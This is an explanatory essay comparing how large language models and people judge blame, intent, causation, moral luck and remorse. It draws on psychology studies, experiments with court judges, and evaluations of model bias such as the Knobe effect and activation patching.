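# How language models assign blame and credit remorse compared with human judges

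## How people assign blame and what remorse changes

People judge wrongdoers by what they meant to do, the harm that followed, what they could have known, and whether they have since apologised or changed. Psychologists have studied such judgments for decades, usually by asking people to rate short written cases. Researchers now give the same kind of case to large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text, and compare their answers with people's. The comparison matters because companies use these models to decide which posts break a platform's rules and to screen job applicants, some of whom have criminal records.

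It is hard to say whether models are harsher or more lenient than people, partly because people do not judge in one way. They answer "how wrong was it?" differently from "how much punishment does he deserve?", and a court judge may react to an apology differently from a member of the public.

### From the event to the blame

If a driver turns across a cycle lane, hits a cyclist and breaks her arm, most people would want to know more before saying how much blame he deserves. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) built their account around what people want to know and in what order.

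An observer who sees a cyclist lying in the road first notices that something has happened that should not have, then asks what caused it. If the cyclist hit a pothole while a car was merely passing, the observer may be upset but has nobody to blame. If the driver helped cause the fall, the observer asks whether he did it on purpose. If he did, the observer considers his reasons. Swerving into the cyclist to settle an argument makes matters worse, while swerving to avoid a child on the crossing is a justification. If it was an accident, the observer asks whether the driver had a duty to prevent it and whether he could have done so. Whether he could have depends on foresight (could he have known she was there?) as well as physical ability (would the brakes have held on ice?). An excuse disputes one of these points. "You were in my blind spot" is a claim that the driver could not have prevented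 the collision, and it fails if the observer thinks he should have turned his head.

The evidence for this order is reasonably good, though much of it comes from the theorists' own laboratory. In one set of experiments, participants read about a bad event and could ask whatever they liked before deciding who was to blame. They asked mainly about causes at first, then about intent once they knew a person had caused the event, then about reasons once they knew the act was deliberate. The pattern was looser for accidents, where people asked about prevention but also about background details and other people's involvement. People showed the same preferences when the experimenters offered them pieces of information and gave them only two seconds to accept or refuse each one.

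People are also expected to give reasons when they blame someone. Malle and colleagues point out that someone can call an act wrong without being able to say why, whereas "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" sounds unacceptable. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later article on the same model, argues that communities expect evidence for blame because a false accusation hurts the accused, the accuser and the community.

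*Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) offers a rival account, in which people often react first to whether they like or dislike what they see, and then review the facts in a way that favours blaming. In Alicke's best-known demonstration, from 1992, participants read about a man who caused an accident while speeding home. They held him more responsible for causing it if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have inferred that the man with the cocaine was driving more recklessly, an inference the study did not measure. They also cite four of their own experiments as evidence against a bias towards blaming, because people lowered their blame on hearing mitigating facts as readily as they raised it on hearing aggravating ones.

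The dispute affects how to interpret any gap between models and people. A model that disagrees with people might be the better judge if dislike of the driver distorts how they read the facts. But if people are drawing sensible inferences about how he drove, the model has failed to account for those inferences.

Foresight and cost can also go into a formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a person did with each thing that he could have done instead:

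blameworthiness = (p − p′) × (N − extra cost) / N

Here p is the probability of the bad outcome given what he did, and p′ is its probability under the alternative, both as he estimated them before acting. If the alternative would not have lowered the risk, the difference between p and p′ counts as zero. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have required of him. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less a given extra cost excuses him. His degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative yields.

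Suppose the driver thought that turning without looking carried a 10% chance of hitting someone, and that a glance over the shoulder would cut it to 2%. A glance has a cost of zero, so his blameworthiness is the full reduction in risk, 0.08. If his only alternative was to brake hard with a lorry close behind, at a cost of 6 where N is 10, his blameworthiness falls to 0.08 × (10 − 6)/10, or 0.032. A driver who reasonably believed there was no risk scores zero.

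### Outcome and luck

That formula uses only what the driver believed beforehand, so its result is the same whether or not the car hit anyone. People's judgments also depend on the outcome. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two friends who drink at a bar, drive home and lose control on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree and, in Massachusetts, can expect a $250 fine, while Peter hits a young girl and faces between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. They behaved alike, and the outcomes differed by chance. Philosophers call it moral luck when something outside a person's control changes how much blame he seems to deserve.

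To find out which judgments luck affects, Cushman used vignettes, short written cases in which a researcher changes one detail at a time. In one, Jenny, a student in a sculpture class, welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether Jenny believed the heat would burn her partner, whether she wanted it to, and whether the burn happened. He did the same with seven other vignettes. A separate group of 160 people answered each question, and he calculated how much of the variation in answers between versions was explained by belief, desire and outcome.

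| Question | What she believed | What she wanted | Whether harm happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People judge how wrong an act was by the state of mind of the person who did it, and the outcome hardly matters. When they assign blame and punishment, they consider state of mind too, but they also give the outcome real weight. So if the driver was reading a message as he turned, people would probably call that about equally wrong whether or not he hit the cyclist, but would blame him a good deal more if he did. The wording of the question therefore matters when researchers compare models with people. A study that asked a model how wrong an act was, and asked people how much blame it deserved, could find a gap even if the model and the people would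 have agreed on both questions.

In a further experiment, Jenny sometimes tried to burn her partner and failed, but the partner then picked up a different piece of hot metal and was burned anyway. Oddly, participants blamed Jenny less in that version than when nobody got hurt at all. Cushman takes this as a sign that people use two processes, tracing a harm back to its cause and judging an act by the mental state behind it. On this account, people who see a burn look for its cause, and they blame Jenny less because she didn't cause it. They have no reason to look for a cause if nobody is burned, so they judge her only on her bad intention.

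The severity of harm seems to affect blame less than whether any harm occurred. Malle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt that found an average correlation of .17 between an outcome's severity and blame, or about 3% of the variation. Cushman's 22% is not directly comparable, because he compared harm with no harm and used average ratings of each case, which removes the differences between participants and makes every factor look larger.

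Outcomes can affect blame for reasons other than luck. A bad crash is some evidence of bad driving, and people may reasonably treat it as such. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, use the term "backwards inference" for cases where the result changes what people believe about the mind of the person who caused it.

The most famous example of an outcome affecting how people judge someone's state of mind is a 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. People in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman whose vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he does not care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of these participants, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "help" in place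 of "harm", and only 23% said that he helped the environment intentionally.

This is the Knobe effect, an asymmetry that researchers have since looked for in language models. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is, roughly, that a person intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their act not affected it. By that test the chairman intended neither the harm nor the help, since he would have run the programme anyway. Cushman reads the finding as showing that people treat foresight as enough to call a blameworthy act intentional but require more for a praiseworthy one. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) instead treats it as a case of people seeing a bad result and inferring a worse intention behind it. On either account, people's judgment of what the chairman did on purpose, which ought to be settled before they assign blame, already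 depends on the outcome.

### Why an apology can help or hurt

All of this concerns the moment of the act, but Malle and colleagues place apology later, among the steps that repair a relationship once someone has assigned blame. Remorse is regret for a wrong that one accepts as one's own, and an apology is one way of expressing it. Reform is a lasting change in behavior, so the driver who permanently stops using his phone at the wheel has reformed, whether or not he ever wrote to the cyclist.

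An apology can change what people conclude from the collision in the cycle lane. In its review of earlier research, *Contrition in the Courtroom* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2013) describes a full apology as accepting responsibility, expressing remorse, offering to make amends and promising not to do it again. By accepting fault, the driver shows that he knows the rule and agrees with it. His promise suggests that the collision doesn't reliably predict how he will drive in future. The apology can also restore some of the cyclist's standing and sense of control. People who accept an apology as sincere tend to see the wrongdoer as less blameworthy, of better character and less likely to offend again.

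Expressing remorse can backfire. "I'm sorry, I wasn't looking" is a confession, and lawyers often advise clients against making one. Listeners may also suspect that an apology is insincere, because it takes little effort and may bring a large benefit. Rachlinski and colleagues describe the case of Edward Oberwise, who was convicted of sexual misconduct with minors and told the court how sorry he was. The judge replied, "I think you are sorry, but I think you are sorry you got caught", and gave him a long prison term. An apology that expresses sympathy without admitting fault can also do harm. In Robbennolt's experiments on civil settlements, people imagining themselves as the injured party were less willing to settle after hearing "I am sorry you were hurt" than after hearing no apology.

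### What professional judges did

The best evidence on court judges comes from six experiments that Rachlinski and colleagues ran with 996 judges at training conferences. Each judge read and decided a case, randomly assigned to either include an apology or not. The researchers didn't tell the judges that they were studying apologies.

| Case | Judges who answered | Average without apology | Average with apology | Statistically significant? |
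|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury from a faulty saw: fair settlement | 122 | $343,400 | $474,100 | No |
| Injury at a barbecue: fair settlement | 85 | $247,700 | $230,900 | No |
| Holiday debt: cancel it? (1 = very likely, 6 = very unlikely) | 111 | 4.50 | 4.46 | No |
| Speeding: fine | 102 | $173 | $246 | Yes |
| Threat to kill a judge: sentence | 310 | 1.92 years | 1.53 years | Yes |
| Street robbery: sentence | 241 | 33.4 months | 31.7 months | Yes |

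The speeding case is the closest to that of the driver and the cyclist. The defendant had driven at 52 miles per hour in a 35 zone, and her average fine was $73 higher when she apologized, telling the judge that she was entirely to blame and would not do it again. In the two criminal cases, the apology reduced the sentence by about a fifth for the threat and about 5% for the robbery. The reduction for the robbery may have been small because Minnesota's sentencing guidelines recommended 33 months and most judges chose that. Of the judges who heard the apology, 23% went below the recommendation, compared with 12% of those who did not hear it.

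Members of the public who take part in studies appear to give far more credit for remorse. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a survey in which participants cut hypothetical sentences for six offences by 30% to 61% when the offender apologised, depending on what else he did to show remorse. The cases differed, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is large.

It is less clear why apologies move judges so little. Judges are not the injured party, but neither were the lay people in that survey. Judges may be worn down by hearing insincere apologies all the time. If so, apologies should have less effect on judges with more years on the bench, but the speeding and threat experiments found no reliable difference, though their samples were small for detecting one. The findings also call for caution because the apologies differed between experiments, and the fullest ones were in the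 criminal cases, where they worked. The victim of the threat was a fellow judge, and the judges read every apology rather than seeing or hearing someone give it.

### Before the verdict and after it

How much an apology helps an accused person depends on when he makes it. Before anyone has decided whether he is guilty, it can be used as evidence against him, and that risk is part of what makes it believable. More than 35 American states have passed laws that keep some apologies out of evidence, so that people can say sorry without losing their case. Critics of these laws argue that an apology made without risk is worth less to the person who receives it.

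A convicted defendant has little left to lose by showing remorse, because his guilt has been decided and remorse can now affect only the sentence. It can have a formal effect, since the federal sentencing guidelines lower the seriousness score of an offence by two levels for a defendant who accepts responsibility. But a defendant who denied fault throughout his trial will struggle to sound contrite afterwards. An innocent defendant is in a worse position, because showing remorse means admitting to something he did not do, which may damage his appeal.

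Studies with mock jurors, people who read or watch a trial for research and give a verdict, mostly fit this pattern on sentencing. In most of the work that Rachlinski and colleagues review, jurors think better of a remorseful defendant and recommend less punishment. There are exceptions. In one study, jurors rated a drunk driver more favorably when he showed remorse but did not recommend a lighter sentence. Findings on the verdict conflict. One experiment found that remorseful defendants were more likely to be convicted, especially if they gave no explanation or only an excuse, while another reportedly found more convictions among defendants who showed no remorse. It is therefore unclear whether remorse shown before the verdict hurts a defendant more, by seeming like a confession, than it helps him by winning sympathy.

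Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells interviewed jurors from capital cases who had chosen between life imprisonment and death. The jurors' view of the defendant's future dangerousness predicted the sentence best. Their view of his remorse was the next best predictor, ahead of how heinous they thought the crime was. However, the interviews took place after the trials, and jurors who had voted for death had a motive to remember the defendant as unremorseful.

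These jurors also reported the remorse they believed they saw, and they could have mistaken anxiety for coldness or a practised lie for sincerity. Rachlinski and colleagues warn that a defendant's race might affect whether a judge finds an apology convincing. A model that reads a transcript can't misread the defendant's face, but the defendant's name, dialect and phrasing might still affect its judgment.

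### Three meanings of "harsher"

Researchers test a model by giving it a vignette with a question and a rating scale, recording its answer, and repeating the process with one detail changed. Some test a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, but most test a fine-tuned one, which has been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A fine-tuned model's judgments may therefore reflect its trainers' preferences as well as the human writing it first learned from.

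Suppose researchers do this with the driver (the numbers here are invented). If he stays silent, lay participants rate his blame at 70 out of 100 and would fine him $400. If he apologises, they rate it at 50 and would fine him $250. A model rates his blame at 55 if he stays silent and 53 if he apologises, and recommends a $600 fine either way.

For the silent driver, the model's level of blame, meaning the average amount it assigns to a given case, is 15 points lower than the participants'. Its sensitivity to remorse, meaning how far the judgment moves when only that fact changes, is 2 points, compared with 20 for the participants. The model therefore blames the driver slightly more than people do once he apologises. It is harsher than people in both versions on the consequence, meaning the penalty that a judge imposes or recommends. The model would therefore seem lenient to someone who saw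 only the ratings of the silent driver, but severe to someone who saw only the fines.

A judge who gives little weight to intent will be harsher on accidents and more lenient on deliberate harm than one who gives it a lot, so low sensitivity is not the same as harshness. A penalty is also an unreliable measure of blame. The traffic judges in the speeding experiment only set a fine, so the extra $73 for the apologetic driver might mean that they blamed her more, or that they blamed her just as much and resented an apology they thought was insincere.

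## Rating experiments on intent and causation

Ratings are the easiest way to compare a model with people, because psychologists have already published many vignettes along with people's answers. Knobe's chairman vignette is an obvious place to start, since people respond so differently to its two versions.

### The Knobe effect before and after fine-tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) asked whether models show the Knobe effect and, if so, whether they acquire it in pretraining or fine-tuning. They chose the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, whose developers publish both pretrained and fine-tuned versions of each model. They used 80 short scenarios built like the chairman's, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one. In one of them, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing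 but not caring that it will kill babies. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally.

Each model answered every scenario 283 times, to match the number of people in an earlier study of the same scenarios. A model's answers vary from run to run because it picks each word at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature governs how often it strays from the likeliest one, and the researchers varied that setting slightly between runs. They then took a simple difference:

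gap = mean rating for harmful side effects − mean rating for helpful side effects

Fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, for example, averaged 9.92 for harm and 6.09 for help, a gap of 3.83.

| Judge | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
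| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B, pretrained | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B, pretrained | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-27B, fine-tuned | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

Every fine-tuned model distinguishes harm from help, while the pretrained models barely do. In two smaller models, the gap between harm and help also grew, from just below zero before fine-tuning to 1.70 and 3.08 after it.

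The human figures come from an experiment by Zucchelli and colleagues with only 22 participants, who rated 20 of the 80 scenarios. Raimondi and colleagues present them as a rough reference point. A gap of 3.83 in a model compared with 3.15 in people is therefore weak evidence that the model has the stronger bias, though the gap of 6.07 in fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B is stronger evidence.

Fine-tuned Llama's gap is about half the human one because it rates helpful side effects as much more intentional than people do (6.55 against 4.47). It also rates harmful ones as more intentional (8.15 against 7.62). Mistral shows the same pattern, and Gemma-2-9B also rates both kinds of side effect higher than people do. In Malle and colleagues' account, calling an act intentional rules out the excuse that the person could not have prevented the harm. A model that readily calls foreseen harm intentional may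 therefore blame a wrongdoer more than people would, even if its gap is small. This is an inference, because Raimondi and colleagues did not ask their models about blame.

The small gaps before fine-tuning could also have a mundane explanation. If a pretrained model doesn't treat the prompt as a question, the number it produces may have little to do with the story. Its gap would then be near zero whatever it had learned from human writing. Including an act that everyone calls deliberate and one that everyone calls an accident would have helped show whether the pretrained models could tell those apart. Raimondi and colleagues think the asymmetry is already latent in the text that models learn from. They argue that predicting the next word doesn't require consistent judgments, whereas fine-tuning rewards coherent answers that people like, and so brings the asymmetry out. Their comparison doesn't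 separate the kinds of fine-tuning, so it can't show which step is responsible.

### Swapping activations between two models

To find out where in the model the asymmetry arises, Raimondi and colleagues used a technique called layer patching. A language model of this kind is a stack of layers. Each word of the prompt enters as a long list of numbers, called its activations, and every layer adds something to the list before passing it up. The model reads its answer off the list that comes out at the top. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama have the same layers in the same order, so activations from partway up one version will fit into the other. At layer 11 of Llama's 32, patching goes like this:

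1. Run a scenario through the pretrained model and save the activations as they leave layer 11.
2. Run the same scenario through the fine-tuned model, and at layer 11 overwrite its activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model finish, and record the rating.
4. Do this for all 80 scenarios and calculate the gap.

The researchers did this at every layer in turn. At the layer where it worked best, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. They also compared the activations for harmful and helpful scenarios, which hardly differed at any layer in the pretrained models but diverged in the middle and upper layers of the fine-tuned models. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias, that the bias is located in a small set of mid-to-late layers, and that a single patch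 can remove it without retraining.

The evidence that fine-tuning introduces the bias is stronger than the evidence about where in the model the bias sits. Overwriting the activations at layer 11 discards everything the fine-tuned model computed in its first eleven layers, leaving a hybrid with pretrained lower layers and fine-tuned upper layers. The hybrid's gap of zero shows that the fine-tuned upper layers do not produce the asymmetry by themselves and need something from the fine-tuned lower layers. The paper reports only the gap after patching, not the ratings behind it, and a model that answered 5 to everything would also have a gap of zero.

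The patch may undo more than the bias. Raimondi and colleagues call it surgical because scores on four standard tests changed by only about 1% on average. For Mistral, however, two large changes offset each other in that average. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 53% to 59%. The pretrained Mistral had scored 43% and 59%. On these tests, the patch therefore moved the model most of the way back to its pretrained version, which never showed the Knobe effect.

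Larger models also show the asymmetry. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) gave Knobe's original story to four fine-tuned chat models (OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat) and collected 100 answers from each. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini always called the harm intentional and never called the help intentional, a sharper split than among Knobe's participants. Llama 2 showed a weaker effect. Almeida and colleagues also asked about blame and praise, and GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 gave the chairman more of both than people did. Claude's ratings changed less between the two versions than people's.

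### Who caused it, and whether it was avoidable

In Malle and colleagues' sequence, people judge cause before intent. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested causal and moral judgment with 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In one, Suzy is sitting on a merry-go-round horse that can bear only one child. Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. It took both children to break it, but people tend to say that Billy caused the break, because he violated a rule.

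The stories vary features that earlier experiments found to affect people's judgments. In the 144 stories about causation, these features include whether the person knew what was going on, whether an event was normal, whether the norm is a rule or just what usually happens, and whether the person acted or failed to act. The other 62 stories are about whether an act was morally permissible. They vary whether the harm was a means to a good result or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, whether the person used physical force, and who stood to benefit.

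Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story. The researchers counted the human answer as "ambiguous" if between 40% and 60% said yes, then measured how often a model's answer of yes, no or ambiguous matched it. GPT-4 matched most often, on 43% of causation stories and 42% of permissibility stories, where guessing would match about a third. These figures understate the models' performance, because people split almost evenly on 29 of the 62 permissibility stories, so a model that always answered yes or no could have matched them on 53% at most. GPT-4 did better on the permissibility stories where people leaned one way. Given one story that most people called permissible and one that most called impermissible, it ranked the pair correctly about 74% of the time.

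Nie and colleagues also measured sensitivity to each feature, which is the average share of yes answers in stories that have it minus the average share in stories that lack it. People named an event as the cause about 25 percentage points more often when it was abnormal. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was even more sensitive to abnormality, and some of the smaller models were not sensitive to it at all. People also treat a broken rule as more of a cause than a broken pattern, but text-davinci-003 and an early ChatGPT model did the reverse. If a driver is speeding on a road where everyone speeds, such a model might be less likely than people to name the speeding as the cause of a crash.

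People rate harm as more permissible when it is a side effect than when it is the means to an end. None of the models' ratings clearly showed this difference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people in rating the use of physical force as less permissible. Those two and Claude also gave much more weight than the other models to whether the harm would have happened anyway, rating it more permissible if so.

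Nie and colleagues checked whether the models had misunderstood the stories by having four of them explain 20 answers each that differed from people's. The oldest, text-curie-001, got the facts of the story wrong in 11 of its 20 explanations, and GPT-4 in none, so GPT-4 seems to have followed the stories but weighed them differently. Nie and colleagues also thought, from the same small sample, that the larger models tended to apply a fixed principle, usually in favour of doing nothing, where people paid attention to the circumstances. The sensitivity figures are fairly rough, because the stories come from many papers and differ in more ways than the feature under study.

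Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, tried to avoid that problem by having GPT-4 write dilemmas to a fixed plan. Each of their 50 scenarios has eight versions, which combine three features that each vary in two ways. In one scenario, an architect named Noor renovates a park, temporarily depriving residents of it. The loss is either the means to better facilities or a side effect of the work. It either could be avoided or would happen anyway because the city has ordered construction there. Either Noor does the renovating, or a colleague does it and Noor fails to prevent it.

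A hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 judged how permissible Noor's conduct was in ten of these scenarios and whether Noor intended the harm. People and both models were less permissive, and saw more intent, when the harm was avoidable and when it was a means to an end. Whether Noor acted or failed to act made little difference to any of their judgments. If anything, people were slightly more accepting of acts than of omissions, although the researchers had expected the reverse from earlier research. They suspect that the presence of a colleague affected this result, because failing to restrain somebody else is an unusual kind of omission.

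GPT-4 distinguished means from side effects in these dilemmas but not clearly in MoCa's. This may be because the generated stories use the phrase "as a means to", which a model could react to without working out what causes what. GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when writing the dilemmas, so the researchers had to generate the two kinds separately. Both models also often failed to give a clear answer about intent, choosing a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating instead.

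GPT-4 and Claude 2 are several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Later evidence on acts and omissions comes from a 2025 paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes their main finding that models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently favour inaction in moral dilemmas. People have this omission bias too, but it is stronger in the models. The finding is consistent with the passivity that Nie and colleagues noticed in 2023. It concerns advice, however, and judging someone afterwards is a different task. If the same tendency carried over, a model would be more lenient than people towards someone who stood by while harm happened, and harsher towards someone who stepped in and caused it.

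### Outcomes, lies and rules

Almeida and colleagues also ran two experiments on moral luck, repeating work by Kneer and Skoczeń in which people first estimated how likely a bad outcome was and then learned whether it had happened. People who learned that it had happened thought it had been more probable, and they gave the person being judged more blame and punishment. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 did the same, apparently much more strongly. The largest effect among people was 0.83 standard deviations, while the models' effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97.

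Those numbers exaggerate the difference. An effect measured in standard deviations grows when the averages move apart, but also when the answers vary less. The models' answers varied about half as much as people's (an average standard deviation of 0.88 against 1.62), which alone would turn an effect of 0.83 into one of about 1.5. The models' smallest effect is no bigger than this, but their largest is about four times as big, so at least some of their extra sensitivity to luck is probably real. Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable answers out of 100 and is best left out of the comparison.

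People become more consistent when they see the good and bad outcomes side by side, since it is then obvious that only luck differs. GPT-4 became even more consistent than people. It put the probability of harm at 50% for both outcomes in all 99 of its valid runs, and it no longer rated the unlucky person as significantly more reckless or negligent. It still assigned that person more blame and punishment, as people do and as Cushman's results on outcomes would suggest. Claude's ratings of blame differed more between the two outcomes when it saw both, and so did most of Llama 2's ratings.

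Moral luck affected these models' judgments of the unlucky driver too, sometimes more than it affected people's. None of these experiments independently varies what a person believed and what actually happened, as Cushman did with Jenny in the sculpture class, so they don't show how a model compares someone who harms another by accident with someone who tries to do harm and fails.

The models matched people more closely on deception. In one story, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well, and the doctor knows that he has been killed. People mostly judged it forbidden for the doctor to lie to save the time it would take to comfort her, but permissible to lie to let her die in peace. In another story, a patient would die of shock if she heard that her son had broken his leg, and people mostly judged that her sister was obligated to tell her he was fine. Across nine such cases,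 GPT-4's average ratings had a correlation of .96 with people's, and Gemini's had a correlation of .82. Both models were less willing than people to call a lie obligatory, even to save a life. Almeida and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had steered GPT-4 away from endorsing deception.

They also tested judgments about whether somebody had broken a rule. A person can violate the words of a rule, its purpose, or both, and the purpose can be good or bad. The original participants, 127 students at an Irish university, thought defeating a rule's purpose counted towards breaking the rule if the purpose was good, but hardly at all if it was bad. All four models showed the same pattern, and GPT-4's averages correlated at .92 with the students'. When the researchers controlled for disapproval of the person's conduct, the pattern disappeared among the students but persisted in GPT-4 and Claude. A model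 used to apply written rules may therefore reach the same decisions as people on a different basis.

### Human drivers and driverless cars

Knobe's chairman vignette is very probably in the training data of a model trained on much of the internet, along with articles explaining how people respond to it. Such a model could repeat the published result without judging the case. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with a new vignette. The study tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a bias that several teams have reported in people, who blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same crash.

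The first experiment reused an older Chinese vignette in which either the driver or the automated system of a partly automated car is at fault for a death. In the new vignette, a supermarket's driver, or its driverless vehicle, swerves to avoid a car that suddenly changes lanes, loses control and kills a pedestrian. Participants and models rated blame from 1 to 10.

| Crash | Judge | Blame on the human driver | Blame on the machine and its maker |
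|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or system causes the crash | Participants | 7.42 | 7.92 |
| | GPT-4 | 8.30 | 9.01 |
| Driver or vehicle swerves to avoid another car | Participants | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| | GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 |

GPT-4 blamed the machine more in both crashes, while GPT-3.5 did so only in the new one. Nobody had published the new vignette, so memory of published results can't easily explain the models' answers to it.

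GPT-4's bias in the swerving crash was about twice the size of people's (2.92 points against 1.49) because it blamed the human driver much less than people did. It blamed the machine as much as people did, to within a hundredth of a point. In the other crash, where the driver was at fault, GPT-4 was harsher on him than people were. This suggests that GPT-4 reacted more strongly than people to whether the driver had done anything wrong, rather than being harsher or more lenient overall. The comparison is loose, though, because the two crashes differ in several ways, and the models read the first vignette in Chinese and the second in English.

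In both crashes, the blame question named the automated system together with its manufacturer, so it compared one driver with a company. In a further experiment, which used four accidents caused by bad luck, the questions were about the car alone. GPT-4 again rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right. But both models tended to rate the car as less responsible than a human driver and its action as less intentional, while American participants in an earlier study had rated it higher on both. The models' stated reasons were that a car has no intentions or consciousness and that its developers share the responsibility. Chu and colleagues leave open whether people's attitude is a bias, since it may be sensible to hold a new technology to a higher standard.

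### What a rating can show

Each of these results depends on answers to one particular wording. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested how much the form of the question matters. They returned to a study by Takemoto in which models had to choose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill, and presented the same pairs of options in 16 formats. For instance, they swapped the order, changed the punctuation, or replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Llama-3.1-70B, the most stable model tested this way, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the pairs, and Llama-2-7B did so for none.

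Some of the preferences in Takemoto's results came from the order of the options. The option that spared the larger group was listed as "Case 1" about three times out of four, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to favor saving more people. When Oh and Demberg balanced the order, some models no longer showed a preference on several of the dimensions. Their test is severe because both options in a dilemma are bad, and the models were far more reliable when one option killed people and the other spared them. It also used forced choices instead of ratings of blame. But Mistral-7B and Llama models of about 8 billion parameters were among the unstable ones, and Raimondi and colleagues measured the Knobe effect in models of this kind, using a single fixed prompt. Models' verdicts on Reddit posts have also been unstable.

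Cheung and colleagues found another distortion of this sort. Dolan reports that the models answered "no" more often than "yes" even when the situation was logically identical. Such a model might answer "no" both to "Should he tell her?" and to "Should he keep it from her?" In an experiment like MoCa, this bias would make the model seem strict when asked whether an act was permissible and lenient when asked whether somebody caused the harm.

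Models can also miss a change that does matter. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 sentences about good and bad conduct from a set on which Dillion and colleagues had found a correlation of .95 between GPT-3.5 and people. They changed a word or two in each sentence to alter its meaning. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They asked 374 people and four models to rate either version from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

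The models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99 on the original sentences, but at only .46 to .64 on the altered ones. Between the two versions, people's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Training a model on human answers made little difference. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on about 10 million responses from psychological experiments, changed its ratings by 1.25 points, compared with 1.18 for the ordinary Llama. One original sentence described a runner who took a shortcut in order to win a marathon. In the altered version, the runner ran on the course in order to win. People gave this a mildly positive 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.9, as though the runner had cheated.

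Part of the drop may come from the altered sentences. Some are very odd, such as one about a person closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people's ratings of them cluster nearer the middle of the scale, which tends to lower a correlation. None of the four models was among the strongest available even in 2025, and newer ones that reason before answering may well avoid the error about the marathon runner. Still, a model whose ratings correlate at .99 with people's on familiar sentences can rate innocent behaviour as wrong.

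Another problem is that several models' answers varied little, even though Almeida and colleagues had chosen settings meant to produce varied answers. Of Knobe's participants, 18% did not think that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. None of 100 GPT-4 runs gave that answer, so the runs did not reflect the disagreement among people. Judgments about broken rules were an exception, with models' answers varying nearly as much as the students'.

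Repeated samples from one model are not a population, though researchers often treat them as one. Chu and colleagues explicitly counted each new chat as an independent participant. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. For fine-tuned Mistral's rating of harmful side effects, that is 0.28/√283, or about 0.017, and ten times as many runs would reduce it to about 0.005. That precision applies only to Mistral's ratings of these scenarios in reply to this prompt. The 283 runs can't be used to predict how another model would answer, or how Mistral would answer if the question were worded differently. Twenty-two people are a small sample, but they are separate judges, so their disagreements give some indication of how the next person might answer.

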